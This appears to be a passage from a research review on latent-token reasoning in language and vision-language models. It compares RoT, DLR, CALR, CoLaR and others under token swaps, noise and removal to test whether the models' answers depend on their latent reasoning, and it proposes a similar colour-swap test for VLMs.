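Monet's dependence on a common part of its latent tokens has a close parallel in models that solve maths problems. RoT (Render-of-Thought) is a VLM that learns latent tokens from images of written solutions. Wei, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CALR*, compared it with DLR, which uses a fixed set of discrete codes instead of continuous vectors, and with their own model, CALR. They changed the latent tokens on 300 word problems and measured accuracy in %:

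| Input to the answer stage | RoT | DLR | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own latent tokens | 43.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
| Tokens from another problem | 42.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| The same tokens for every problem | 43.0 | 53.0 | 1.1 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 1.0 | 52.0 | 1.7 |
| No latent tokens | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.8 |
| Own tokens, but no question | 2.0 | 1.0 | 61.9 |

RoT does just as well when its latent tokens are replaced with tokens from another problem, and 98% of its answers stay the same. It needs tokens of a familiar kind in that position, but they can come from a different problem. Wei and colleagues describe them as interchangeable control signals. Noise and removal both make RoT look entirely dependent on its latent reasoning because they take these familiar tokens away. The random vectors had the same length as the real tokens, so matching the length was not enough to keep RoT working.

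Chen and colleagues found the same insensitivity when they added misleading words to the start of maths problems. RoT solved 24.3% of the original problems with the latent tokens it had generated for them, and 23.7% with those it had generated for the misleading versions. Because two research groups found this insensitivity, it is less likely to depend on one set-up.

DLR keeps nearly all its accuracy under every change to its latent tokens. Accuracy slightly understates the effect, because 7% of its answers changed when it received tokens from another problem. In the last row, DLR solved only 1% of the problems from its tokens without the question, so it could not use them as a complete backup. That drop may partly reflect the disturbance of removing the question, because DLR was not designed to work without one.

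Wei and colleagues attribute these failures to how such models are trained. One part of the training objective rewards latent tokens that resemble a solution, and another rewards correct answers, but the model can get the answer directly from the question instead of using the latent tokens. To prevent this, they trained CALR with an additional network that must recover the answer from the latent tokens without seeing the question. A separate decoder must recover the written solution from the same tokens.

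CALR's accuracy drops to 1.4% when latent tokens from another problem replace its own, even though the question is still available. The replacements are real latent tokens, and the same swap preserved RoT's accuracy, so the drop is unlikely to come from an unfamiliar kind of vector. CALR does seem to need the tokens' content. But its accuracy without latent tokens is 0.8%, well below the 26.2% that a model trained to answer directly achieved on the full test set. Part of the drop after removal may therefore occur because CALR never learned to answer without them.

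### Evidence that the content reaches the answer

Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, used much stronger noise to test four language models that reason with latent tokens but process no images. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 100 in every dimension. In their version based on GPT-2, the latent tokens have 768 dimensions and an average length of 24.4, so

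noise length / token length ≈ 100√768 / 24.4 ≈ 114.

The expected similarity between the noisy token and the original is then about 0.009, less than the roughly 0.036 typical of two unrelated 768-dimensional vectors. Unlike noise at three standard deviations, noise this strong replaces the token almost completely.

The table shows the accuracy (%) of the versions based on Llama-3.2-1B. GSM8K contains maths word problems, and ProsQA contains logic questions with two possible answers. The model in the last row reasons in ordinary words, and Cui and colleagues added the noise to the word just before the answer.

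| Model | GSM8K, clean | GSM8K, noise | ProsQA, clean | ProsQA, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Reasoning in words | 61.7 | 0.03 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

Cui and colleagues take the contrast with the last row as evidence that latent models use shortcuts, while ordinary reasoning depends on its steps. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT keep their accuracy on ProsQA under noise, which supports the first claim. The last row is poor evidence for the second, because a model that had lost its reasoning could still guess between the two answers and be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.4% means that the noise prevented the model from giving a sensible answer at all.

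The losses on GSM8K are easier to interpret because Cui and colleagues also ran the models with no latent steps. CODI then solved about 30% of the problems, close to its 27.5% under noise, so most of its drop under noise probably comes from the missing reasoning. The description of the noise test refers to a single latent token, so earlier latent steps may have remained intact and helped preserve accuracy. Removing all the steps excludes that possibility.

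CoLaR relied most on its latent steps. Without them, its accuracy fell to nearly zero on GSM8K and to about 50% on ProsQA, the level of guessing. Cui and colleagues attribute this reliance to CoLaR's training, which requires each latent token to match the average of several words of a written solution.

The swaps by Chen and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they restore correct answers as well as removing them. CoLaR's accuracy on the original maths problems fell from 27.3% to 1.0% when it received the latent tokens from their misleading versions. Its accuracy on the misleading versions rose from 0% to 25.3% when it received the tokens from the originals. Disturbance could explain the fall, but it is very unlikely to produce correct answers to a quarter of the problems. Removing the misleading tokens is also unlikely to explain the rise, since CoLaR solves few problems when noise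 replaces its tokens. The tokens from the original problems must have supplied something that led to the correct answers.

Wei and colleagues also predicted which wrong answer a change should produce. CALR generates its 32 latent tokens in four blocks of eight. The researchers replaced the second block with one from another problem that had the same final answer but a different intermediate result, then let CALR generate the remaining two blocks. Suppose the original problem finds that a shop has 12 apples and then doubles this to get 24, while the other problem also has the answer 24 but an intermediate result of 10. If CALR uses the inserted result, it should answer 20, which is not the answer to either problem.

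In two sets of 120 problems, the predicted answer appeared in 75% and 80% of cases. When the researchers inserted the block only at the final reading stage, without regenerating the later blocks, the predicted answer appeared in 0.8% of cases. As a control, they inserted blocks from problems with the same intermediate result but a different final answer, and CALR still gave the original answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases. General disturbance would not produce this pattern, because it would not favour the number that follows from the inserted result.

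These findings about CoLaR and CALR come from maths problems in text, so they do not show that any model reasons about photographs this way. But the same design would work for a VLM. An experimenter could take latent tokens the model generated for a yellow banana and insert them while it answers a question about a green one. If the answer changes to "yellow" much more often than to other colours, and tokens from another green banana leave it unchanged, the tokens carry colour information that the model uses. If the answer remains "green", the experimenter should check how much the two sets of tokens differ before concluding that the model ignores them.
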